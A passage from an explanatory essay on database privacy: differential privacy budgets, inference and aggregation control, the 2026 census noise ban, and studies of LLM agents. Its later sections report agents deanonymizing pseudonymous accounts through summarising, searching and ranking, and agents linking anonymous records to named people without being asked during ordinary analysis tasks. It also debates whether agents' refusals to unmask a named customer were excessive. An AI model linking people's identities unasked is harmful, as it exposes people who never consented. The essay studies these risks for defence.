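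The owner can't make ε as small as he likes, either. With 10,000 employees and an ε of one millionth, changing every record in the company would alter the probability of any answer by only about 1 percent, so the answers would look almost the same if everybody had a warning as if nobody did. Dwork and colleagues point out that useful statistics always leak something.

### Noise for a count and for a total

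One person's record can change a count by at most 1. To hide that change, the system adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. The density at *y* is proportional to e^(−ε|*y*|), so moving 1 further from zero divides the density by e^ε.

Suppose the true number of warnings is 7 if Dodd has had one and 6 if she hasn't, and the system reports some number *t*. The distances from *t* to 7 and from *t* to 6 differ by at most 1, so neither true count can make *t* more than e^ε times as likely as the other does, which is what the definition requires.

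The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. (The 2006 paper gives it as 1/ε, which leaves out the √2.) With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the error is below 3 about 95 percent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 600 but could easily make a count of 4 misleading.

Totals need more noise because one person can change them by more. Dwork and colleagues call the largest possible change the sensitivity of the query, and they multiply the noise by it. Sensitivity depends on the values a record could hold, not the ones it does hold, because if the noise depended on the real top salary, the amount of noise would reveal that salary. In Snowflake, the database owner sets a range of possible values for each column, and Snowflake's *Adjust privacy controls* advises narrowing the range to reduce the noise.

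For a company with 10,000 employees, salaries capped at $200,000 and a payroll of $600 million, a single total at ε = 1 has noise of about $283,000, or 0.05 percent. For the college, with salaries capped at $25,000, the noise is about $35,000 on a payroll of $194,000, or 18 percent. A user who tries the individual tracker on Dodd needs two totals. If he uses ε = 0.5 for each, the difference between them has noise of about $100,000, while Dodd's salary is only $15,000.

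### Why the user's skill makes no difference

The definition covers every possible set of answers and makes no assumptions about the user. Suppose he feeds the answers into a program that outputs "yes" if it infers that Dodd has had a warning. Certain sets of answers produce a "yes". Changing her record changes the probability of each of those sets by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the probability of a "yes" by at most the same factor. This holds whatever method he uses and however much computing power he has.

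Outside knowledge doesn't weaken the bound either, because the bound applies to every pair of databases, including those that remain after a user has ruled out all the others. Earlier definitions assumed an adversary who knew every record but one, whereas Dwork and colleagues' version covers adversaries with any amount of prior knowledge, so the owner doesn't have to guess what users already know.

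The access rules discussed earlier failed once *c*, the cost of deriving a fact, dropped below *v*, its value. The limit set by ε stays the same even if *c* is zero.

### How the losses add up

If a user gets two answers, one with privacy loss ε₁ and one with ε₂, the total privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is called basic composition. The probability of seeing both answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Changing one record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂, so their product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

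The proof also covers a user who picks his second question after studying the first answer. By the time he asks it, both the first answer and the second question are fixed, so the noise on the second answer limits what that answer can reveal, however cleverly he chose the question.

Dwork and colleagues therefore described ε as a "privacy budget" that a series of queries uses up. When it runs out, the system refuses further queries. As with a simulatable auditor, the refusal reveals nothing about the data.

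The budget also stops a user from gaining accuracy by repeating a question and averaging the answers. If the total ε is 1 and the user asks 100 times, each answer gets an ε of 0.01 and has noise of 141. The average has noise of about 14, ten times as much as a single answer that used the whole budget.

For long series of queries, a later theorem called advanced composition gives a tighter limit. If each of *k* answers costs ε, the total loss is at most

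ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1),

with an allowance of δ, a small probability by which the guarantee may fall short. Losses from different answers partly cancel, because one noisy answer may suggest that Dodd has had a warning and the next that she hasn't. The total therefore tends to grow with the square root of the number of answers. The theorem also covers questions chosen in the light of earlier answers, since the limit on each new answer holds whatever came before.

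The next table shows the standard deviation of the noise on each count when the total ε is 1. The last column allows a δ of one in a million.

| Number of counts | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | no improvement |
| 100 | 141 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 770 |

### What this means for an agent

The o3 agent described earlier would use up a budget for 100 counts in fewer than eight tasks, and each count would be off by about 141 if the budget were split evenly. In a company with 10,000 employees, an error of that size is tolerable in a count across the whole company but makes a count within a department of 200 useless. If an agent asked 10,000 questions, each answer would be off by about 770, even with the better theorem.

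An agent can get more accurate counts from the same privacy budget by asking for a table. If it asks for the number of warnings in each of 100 departments separately, each count has noise of 141 under basic composition. But each employee belongs to only one department, so changing one record changes at most two counts, however many departments there are. If the system treats the table as a single query, it can give all 100 counts with noise of about 2.8. A skilled querier therefore still does better than an unskilled one under differential privacy, but the advantage is better statistics about groups.

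A different danger is that the agent may not know about the noise. According to Snowflake's *Implementing differential privacy*, analysts can't tell that a table has this protection unless they ask for the noise interval, so the owner should inform them. In the bonus example, an uninformed agent could subtract one noisy total from another and report that the colleague received $90,000, or minus $30,000. The $90,000 figure would be almost pure noise, but it might start a serious quarrel at work.

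Liu and colleagues found that SAFENLIDB, their method for training models to refuse dangerous queries, gave lower average errors at every privacy budget they tried than language models querying a differentially private database. Lower errors make the answers more useful, but they are to be expected, because a model that refuses some queries can answer the rest exactly. SAFENLIDB also misses some attacks, whereas the differential privacy bound has no exceptions.

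### A budget for each user, or one for everybody

If every user has a budget of 1, ten managers who pool their answers can reach a total loss of 10, enough to multiply someone's odds by 22,000. The owner could guard against pooling by dividing a total of 1 among all 500 people with access. Each would then have 0.002, and a single count would use all of it and have noise of about 707.

If all users share one privacy budget, they gain nothing by colluding, because the system already counts every answer against the same total. But one agent exploring the data can use up the budget for everyone, as with a shared audit record.

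AWS's *Differential privacy policy* describes one budget for all the protected tables in a collaboration, because the same people may appear in several of them. When the budget runs out, the member running queries has to stop until it renews or the owner increases it. Snowflake instead keeps a separate budget for each customer account, shared by all the analysts in that account. Two partner companies with an account each could therefore combine their answers and reach twice the limit. The data owner would have no warning, because Snowflake doesn't let owners monitor the privacy loss in other companies' accounts.

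### Answers prepared in advance

An owner can avoid much of this by storing answers. If a user asks a question that somebody has already asked, the system can return the same noisy number without using more of the budget, since repeating it reveals nothing new. The owner can also use the whole budget once to produce a set of tables and publish them. Any number of people and agents can then read and combine the tables without increasing the privacy loss. This is the only arrangement in which the budget can't run out, provided the owner doesn't later answer live questions from the same data.

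The owner has to guess what people will want to know. Dwork and colleagues proved that no set of answers prepared in advance can serve every question, unless the number of people grows exponentially with the number of facts about each person. Each question in their proof uses a different random selection of facts for every person and counts the people for whom an odd number of the selected facts are true. Payroll analysts don't need such counts, and a good set of answers to a known list of questions may still be possible.

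Synthetic data is another way to prepare answers. The system spends the budget on learning patterns from the real records, then uses those patterns to generate artificial ones. Users can query the artificial records without limit, but will get poor answers about any pattern the system didn't learn. These records aren't necessarily private, because the guarantee depends on how the system learned the patterns. In an overview, Snowflake lists synthetic data as a separate feature from differential privacy and suggests it for purposes such as testing.

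Synthetic data suits agents because many of their queries are exploratory. *PIMENTO* (2026), a system for querying text, has a language model build database queries step by step and try them on a synthetic database. It accepts only queries compatible with differential privacy and drops partial queries whose sensitivity is too high. A query scores higher if other candidates produce similar results. An agent that worked this way could make its mistakes on the synthetic database and use the privacy budget only for the final question.

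Agents can also use less of the budget when some figures can be calculated from others. A system can add noise only to the underlying figures and calculate the rest from the noisy values, which uses no more of the budget. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with the total budget held fixed. At the smallest budget, which averaged 0.62, the error in sorting cases into risk classes fell from 11.5 to 5.4 percent with one type of noise, and from 15.7 to 10.1 percent with another.

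### Budgets that renew

A company that queries its data every day can't easily work with a privacy budget that runs out permanently. Snowflake resets the recorded privacy loss to zero every week by default. Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets* justifies the reset by arguing that analysts haven't yet learned anything about the new data that has arrived.

That is reasonable for a table of this week's sales but not for a staff table where most rows are the same as last week. Users keep what they learned about Dodd in earlier weeks, so after a year of weekly renewals, the limit on what they can learn about her is 52 times the weekly budget. AWS makes renewal optional and monthly. It warns that renewal can reveal "arbitrary amounts of information" about rows that people keep querying, and advises owners to avoid renewing in that case.

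The commercial settings also differ greatly in size:

| | Total budget | Noise on each result | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, default | 233 | Up to 0.5 of the budget per count, sum or average | Weekly |
| AWS Clean Rooms, allowed range | 1 to 20 | Enough to hide 10 to 100 users | Monthly, if the owner chooses it |

The Snowflake figures come from Snowflake's *CREATE PRIVACY POLICY* and the AWS range from AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput*. Google Cloud similarly lets the owner of shared data require differential privacy and set a budget.

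Taken at face value, a total ε of 233 gives no meaningful guarantee, since e^233 is a number with 102 digits. Snowflake estimates that this budget permits about 1,000 results with a maximum ε of 1 each, so its accounting must be more complicated than adding up the maximums. A textbook Laplace system that had the same settings and simply added up the ε of each query would allow 466 counts a week, each with noise of about 2.8. If a user asked 466 times how many female computer science professors have had a warning, and each answer had fresh noise, the average would be off by only about 0.13, which is accurate enough to tell 0 from 1.

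Large budgets like this still stop casual snooping, because a single subtraction gives a meaningless result. They may also be the only settings at which analysts find the data useful. But protecting the secret again depends on the number of queries needed to uncover it, and an agent can easily send 466. Snowflake's *Querying data protected by differential privacy* gives a delay of 7 seconds or more for a basic query, so all 466 could finish in about an hour.

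### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

The US Census Bureau added differentially private noise to the 2020 census, with a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting tables, close to the top of the range that AWS allows. That is far too high for the worst-case bound to be reassuring. In the simulated attack on the 2010 data, though, the 2020 system's noise reduced the accuracy of the reconstruction to about the level of guessing for the most exposed residents. The bound covers an adversary who can extract everything the noise permits, and that attack extracted much less.

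The Bureau can no longer use the method. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the two agencies to protect people by coarsening the figures, such as by rounding them or combining age groups. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), the Bureau's leaders interpret the ban as covering household swapping and all "formally private methods", which include differential privacy.

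The published 2020 results will stay as they are. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concern that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration of its 2030 methods in mid-2027. It has also indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of its American Community Survey, as Quinterno (2026) explains in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*.

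People who draw school districts have good reason to dislike noise in the counts for small places, but coarsening adds error too. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 typically moves it by about 3, twice the noise on a single count at ε = 1. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from an association of people who use public data, argues that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding. It also warns that rural areas may lose their figures altogether, since 33 counties in Kansas alone have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

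Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. Swapping didn't prevent the reconstruction of the 2010 records, but the order bans it too, so the Bureau will have to publish far less detail to get the same protection. It will also have to check that readers can't combine the remaining tables to reconstruct records, without a theorem that adds up the privacy loss.

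### How software can break the guarantee

The proofs describe ideal noise and a user who sees only the answers. Real systems can fail on both counts.

Response time can reveal what a record contains. A user may be able to write a condition that runs slowly only when it checks the record of a female computer science professor with a warning. If the answer takes ten seconds instead of one, he learns that Dodd has a warning, whatever number the query returns. The system has to make its response time independent of the records, usually by making every query take equally long.

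Computer arithmetic causes a subtler failure. Programs commonly produce Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random fraction. Computers store such fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the result can take only certain values, with tiny gaps between them. Some reported numbers might then be possible if the true count is 6 but not if it is 7. A user who sees one of these numbers can rule out 7 by checking the last digits, however large the noise was. A program can prevent this by drawing its noise with exact arithmetic. AWS uses a noise generator that it has proved correct.

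Error messages can also leak private information. A query that divides by "salary minus 15,000" will crash only if somebody in the group earns exactly $15,000. AWS's system guards against queries designed to cause certain errors, such as those from numbers too large to store.

Mistakes can also occur in the design of a private algorithm, which *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can check privacy proofs, describes as error-prone even for specialists. An owner can then undo a sound design with one command. In Snowflake, a command that changes one budget setting resets any others it doesn't include to their defaults. If an owner turned renewal off and later changed only the total, the budget would go back to renewing weekly.

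### What stays unprotected

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about a whole group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a database that shows a link between smoking and heart disease. Anyone who knows that X smokes will now think X more likely to develop heart disease, whether or not X was in the database. Similarly, if noisy statistics show that nearly everyone in a large sales grade received a 10 percent bonus, the manager can make a good guess at his colleague's bonus. She may feel exposed, but removing her record would not have prevented the guess.

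The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the system protects single rows with an ε of 0.5 and a customer has made 50 purchases, one per row, her data as a whole is protected only with an ε of 25, because the bound multiplies by the number of rows. Snowflake can treat all of a person's records as one unit, as it can for minimum group sizes, if the data owner names a column that identifies people. This works only if the identifiers match across tables. If one table lists customers by email address and another by number, Snowflake can't link the records that belong to the same person.

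Some jobs require exact records. A payroll clerk has to pay Dodd $15K, and a doctor needs a patient's actual blood type. A differentially private system can't provide these facts because it is designed to prevent anyone from learning them. The data's owner therefore has to exempt such people, and Snowflake's policies let owners give chosen users unrestricted access to a protected table. As with minimum group sizes, the budget doesn't limit a data agent that connects through an exempt account.

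## Can separate harmless facts be kept from being joined?

Adding noise can protect a total, but random errors would make a staff directory useless. Organisations have to give out many exact facts about named people, such as where they work and at what grade. Each fact may be harmless on its own, but someone who combines two or three can learn a secret without doing any arithmetic.

### When rank reveals pay

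Designers of military databases worked on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. In these databases, every item has a classification level, every user has a clearance, and users can read only items at or below their own level. A user may still be able to deduce a higher-level fact from lower-level ones, which is called the inference problem.

Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give the example of an employer that pays everyone of the same rank the same salary. Salaries are top secret, but ranks are only secret. Suppose a user with secret clearance can read this list:

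| Name | Rank |
|---|---|
| Avery | Captain |
| Boyd | Captain |
| Chen | Major |
| Drake | Major |

To work out salaries from ranks, he needs to know what each rank earns. A published pay scale would give him everyone's salary. Without one, he can still use his own payslip. If he is Boyd and earns $80,000, he knows that Avery, who has the same rank, earns $80,000 too. If Chen mentions her salary, he also knows Drake's, since they share a rank. Su and Ozsoyoglu point out that the database can't prevent this, because every employee knows his own rank and salary.

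The owner can stop the leak by making ranks top secret as well. But if job title and office together determine rank, anyone who can read both can work out the rank, and from it the salary, so the owner has to raise the level of titles or offices too. Su and Ozsoyoglu showed that such leaks are impossible if, in every rule of this kind, at least one of the facts the user starts from has as high a level as the fact they can deduce. There may be many ways to meet this condition, and finding the one that hides as little useful information as possible is NP-complete. They used an exact search anyway, because they expected most databases to have few such rules.

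Even the best solution hides facts that people need. For example, an officer with secret clearance who assigns duties by rank can no longer see anyone's rank. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a review of this research by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, notes that some facts can't be given a higher classification because they are already public.

### Collections that are more sensitive than their parts

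Ashby and colleagues distinguish inference from the aggregation problem, in which a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified even though each number in it is unclassified. Similarly, knowing about one broken circuit in a communications network is of little use to an attacker, but a list of all the broken circuits could show which remaining line's failure would bring the network down.

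In the rank example, a definite rule leads from facts the user may read to one he may not. With the phone book, the owner declares that the whole is more sensitive than the entries. The owner usually has some inference in mind, and Ashby and colleagues advise working out what it is. The book might reveal how many people the agency employs or who its specialists are. If the concern is the specialists, the owner can hide their entries and leave the switchboard number readable.

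The owner also has to decide how many entries are too many. If the limit is 300 out of 1,000, the owner can divide the book into ten blocks of 100 and let each employee open three. But an employee who needs a number from a fourth block can't look it up, and four employees whose blocks cover all ten can still put the whole book together.

Alternatively, an administrator can search the logs for people who look up unusually many numbers. Ashby and colleagues warn that a determined adversary can avoid detection by collecting the data slowly. At five numbers per working day, copying 1,000 entries would take about ten months. Few people would keep that up, but an agent could do it on a daily schedule without further attention from its user.

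### Hiding the link

Sometimes two lists are harmless and only the connection between them is secret. A contractor might let its staff see the names of its clients and projects, but not which client is paying for which project. In such cases, Ashby and colleagues recommend putting the connections in a separate table and classifying only that table, so that staff can still use both lists.

This works only if the separate table is the only way to get from one list to the other. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from an internal US National Security Agency journal, gives the example of an organisation whose specialty, Russian language, is confidential. An unclassified user is allowed to look up the organisation's phone number, find employees with that number in the phone book, and then look up what those employees specialise in.

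Software can search a database's design for such routes. It treats each column as a point and each table as a link between points, then lists every route from one point to another. If the direct route is confidential and a longer one is unclassified, the longer one is a possible leak. DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI, did this for tables linked by shared keys. It could also close routes automatically by raising classifications, choosing the changes with the lowest penalties, as set by its user. A person still had to judge whether two routes meant the same thing, since a few Russian speakers on the staff, for example, don't prove that the organisation specialises in Russian.

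A search of the database design also misses rules that hold for only some of the records. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a research page from the University of California, Davis, notes that job title doesn't determine salary in general, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts. It may still determine salary for lower-ranking jobs. If a designer rejected the rule because of the vice-presidents, users could still infer junior employees' salaries from their job titles.

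### Cover stories

Hiding a fact can draw attention to it. If a flight's cargo field is blank, a curious user may look for the contents elsewhere. The database can instead store two records for the same flight, a true one for cleared users and a plausible false one for everyone else.

*Inference and Cover Stories* describes two ways a cover story can fail. In one example, a reconnaissance flight is listed as a delivery of medical supplies to Europe. But other unclassified tables show who the pilot is, which organisation the pilot belongs to, and that this organisation flies reconnaissance missions. The owner would also have to change or reclassify at least one of those facts.

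In the other example, the clue is in the cover story, which shows unclassified users the vaguer specialty "Language" for the Russian-language organisation but keeps its real phone number. That number is the first step on the route through the phone book. A false number would block the route, but then unclassified staff couldn't call the organisation.

An agent that compares every table it can read is more likely than a busy clerk to notice such contradictions. Cover stories also mislead honest users, since someone planning medical deliveries would count on supplies that don't exist. The military may tolerate such errors in a database, but a company could hardly keep false salaries where its own employees would find them.

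### Access that depends on what you have read

In 1989, Brewer and Nash described a rule from the financial industry that they called the Chinese Wall. A consultant who has seen one bank's confidential plans must not advise a competing bank. According to Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, the system enforces this by sorting companies into groups of competitors and letting each consultant read about at most one company in each group. If one group is banks A and B and the other is oil companies X and Y, a new consultant may open any file. Once she has read A's file, she can't open B's, but she can still choose between X and Y.

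The rule is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Ashby and colleagues point out that it doesn't address the aggregation problem, because nobody has declared the two banks' files more sensitive together than apart. But an owner could still use the rule to stop an inference. If the owner put the list of ranks and the pay scale in the same group, each user could read either one but never both.

Letting each user read only one of the files would stop someone who depends on the database for both facts, but not Boyd, who already knows what a captain earns, or two colleagues who choose different files and then share what they read. The rule is also stricter than necessary when a secret takes three facts to deduce, because users could safely read any two but may read only one.

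### What the owner can't list

These defences all require the owner to list the dangerous connections in advance, or at least the places to look for them. Ashby and colleagues list the kinds of information people use to make inferences, which include the database's contents, the names of its tables and the sudden disappearance of a record, as well as outside information such as professional knowledge and common sense. Many researchers considered only what the database contained. Ashby and colleagues report that a general solution is impossible because nobody can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

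Their review also describes Marks's way around part of this problem. The database owner checks only where the user's reasoning would start and end, not the steps between. If two captains earn different salaries, no rule can lead from "captain" to one exact salary, even a rule the owner doesn't know. If the visible facts do determine the secret, the owner can't guarantee that it will stay hidden, because a rule from outside the database might connect them.

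A table that shows names will almost always fail this test, because each name goes with only one salary. Removing the names often isn't enough, because a few known facts can single someone out just as a name does, as in a tracker attack. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87 percent of Americans. Even a table that passes the test may not protect salaries much if one captain earns $80,000 and the other $81,000.

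### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A unique combination of facts is dangerous only if someone can find the same combination attached to a name. Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich and one at Anthropic, tested how well AI agents make that match using ordinary online posts.

One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and nearly always declined to answer for the rest.

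Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours to do the same work. Two hours would cost $120 at the $60 hourly rate used in the bonus example.

The 338 users had not hidden their identities, and the researchers acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent gave names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine correct. They checked the names by hand, so this count is less certain.

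In a second experiment, a system built on language models searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Language models first summarised what each profile revealed. A search by similarity of meaning then produced a shortlist of 100 accounts. One model chose the best match from the shortlist, and a stronger model checked it. The system named a match only when its confidence was high enough.

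With that threshold set so that 99 percent of the system's answers were right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. The similarity search alone found 4.4 percent. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings, found 0.1 percent. The older method compares fixed lists of attributes such as cities and programming languages, so it can't use a passing remark about a former boss.

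Lermen and colleagues doubt that model providers can block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous accounts.

### Identifying people by accident

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents also identify people when nobody asks them to. They made pairs of tables with ten people in each table. In each pair, one table was anonymous, the other identified its people, and exactly one person was in both. The tables shared five kinds of facts, two of them distinctive, such as how often a customer asked for refunds.

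In the ordinary version of the task, the user asked a business question that needed both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another version, the user named a customer and asked the agent to find that person in the anonymous table. The researchers ran each version on 60 pairs of tables, with and without an instruction to protect privacy. The results table shows how often the agent made the link.

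| Model | Ordinary task | With privacy instruction | Named customer | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 72% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 98% | 3% |

Agents probably make these links in ordinary tasks because matching up records is a sensible first step when a question involves two tables. Someone who only wanted a sales analysis may then learn who wrote an anonymous review.

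The privacy instruction lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user named a customer, Claude's completion rate fell from 99 to 45 percent. Ko and colleagues treat this as excessive refusal, but the request was to unmask a particular person, so many of the refusals may have been right.

These tables were tiny and always contained a match, so the rates don't apply to a real customer database. The same study repeated the Netflix attack on 1,000 anonymous rating histories. Given only two of a person's film ratings, with some errors in the scores and dates, GPT-5 picked the right history 79 percent of the time. The 2008 method was right 56 to 60 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 was right 53 percent of the time, with large differences between runs. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97 percent of the time. The agents mainly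 reduce the expertise needed, since a specialist has to design and tune the older method, while the agents had only general instructions in plain language.

### Splitting the facts among several agents

A company could give each department its own agent, so that no agent holds enough facts to reveal a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested this on 119 invented scenarios. In one, the first agent has customers' names, the second has a list of what each customer number bought, and the third has insurance records. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

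In the first defence, each agent estimated the questioner's intent. In the second, the agents pooled their records of the questioner's requests and voted on each new request, and a single vote against blocked it. The comparison group reasoned step by step, without either defence.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that revealed something | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neither | 68.9% | 68.9% |
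| Qwen3-32B | Estimating intent | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Voting | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Neither | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estimating intent | 3.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Neither | 29.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Estimating intent | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Voting | 12.0% | 66.3% |

Estimating intent lowered the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 2 to 13 percentage points. Agents under both defences, intent estimation and voting, also had a list of the sensitive combinations, which the comparison group lacked. Qwen agents with only the list completed 76.4 percent of the harmless tasks, and adding voting lowered that by about 6 points. Voting appears to have no effect only when its results are compared with those of the group that lacked the list. GPT-5 agents with the list and a record of past questions let only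 7.9 percent of attacks reveal anything, without needing a vote.

The attacker always had a correct plan for combining the answers, so the leak rates are probably close to the highest this attacker could achieve. But the list makes the test easier for the defenders, because a real owner would have to write it and couldn't include combinations nobody had thought of. Voting also works only if the agents recognise that all the questions come from the same person.

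### The case for withholding

None of these defences matches the guarantee of differential privacy, which holds whatever the user knows and however he reasons. Marks's test comes closest because it covers rules nobody has thought of, but few tables about people would pass it, and it doesn't protect against a user who knows more about a person in the table from other sources. The other defences stop only the connections that an owner listed or a model happened to detect.

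Lermen and colleagues write that differential privacy doesn't account for attacks like theirs, because it assumes direct matching or statistical queries. I think that is mistaken, since the guarantee holds against any method of attack, including language models. The main obstacle is that a person's posts are written entirely by her and her directory entry is entirely about her, so adding enough noise to hide her contribution would make either one useless to readers.

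The remaining option is to give out fewer facts. Users can't combine facts they never receive. Owners also can't take back data once they release it, so future models will be able to analyse it too. According to Lermen and colleagues, earlier research on anonymised tables found that withholding the data was generally the only effective protection, and they want people to reconsider releasing text as well. They also accept that the text is what makes online communities valuable. People inside an organisation need facts to do their jobs, and most would lose access if the owner restricted every item as tightly as the most sensitive combination.

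Withholding even some of the facts helps. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the system tried to match two halves of a Reddit user's history by the films mentioned in each, with the threshold set so that 90 percent of its answers were right. It found 48.1 percent of the users whose halves shared at least ten films, but only 3.1 percent of those whose halves shared one.

For a company, this means leaving out columns that a task doesn't need. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an early design, the Hippocratic database, that attaches a purpose to each piece of data and checks it whenever someone asks for access. A duty roster needs names and ranks but no salaries, while a pay analysis needs ranks and salaries but no names. If the two lists share only rank, someone with both can usually narrow a colleague's salary only to the salaries paid at her rank. But if everyone at each rank earns the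 same amount, the two lists together reveal every salary, and the company has to choose between letting staff see ranks and keeping pay secret.
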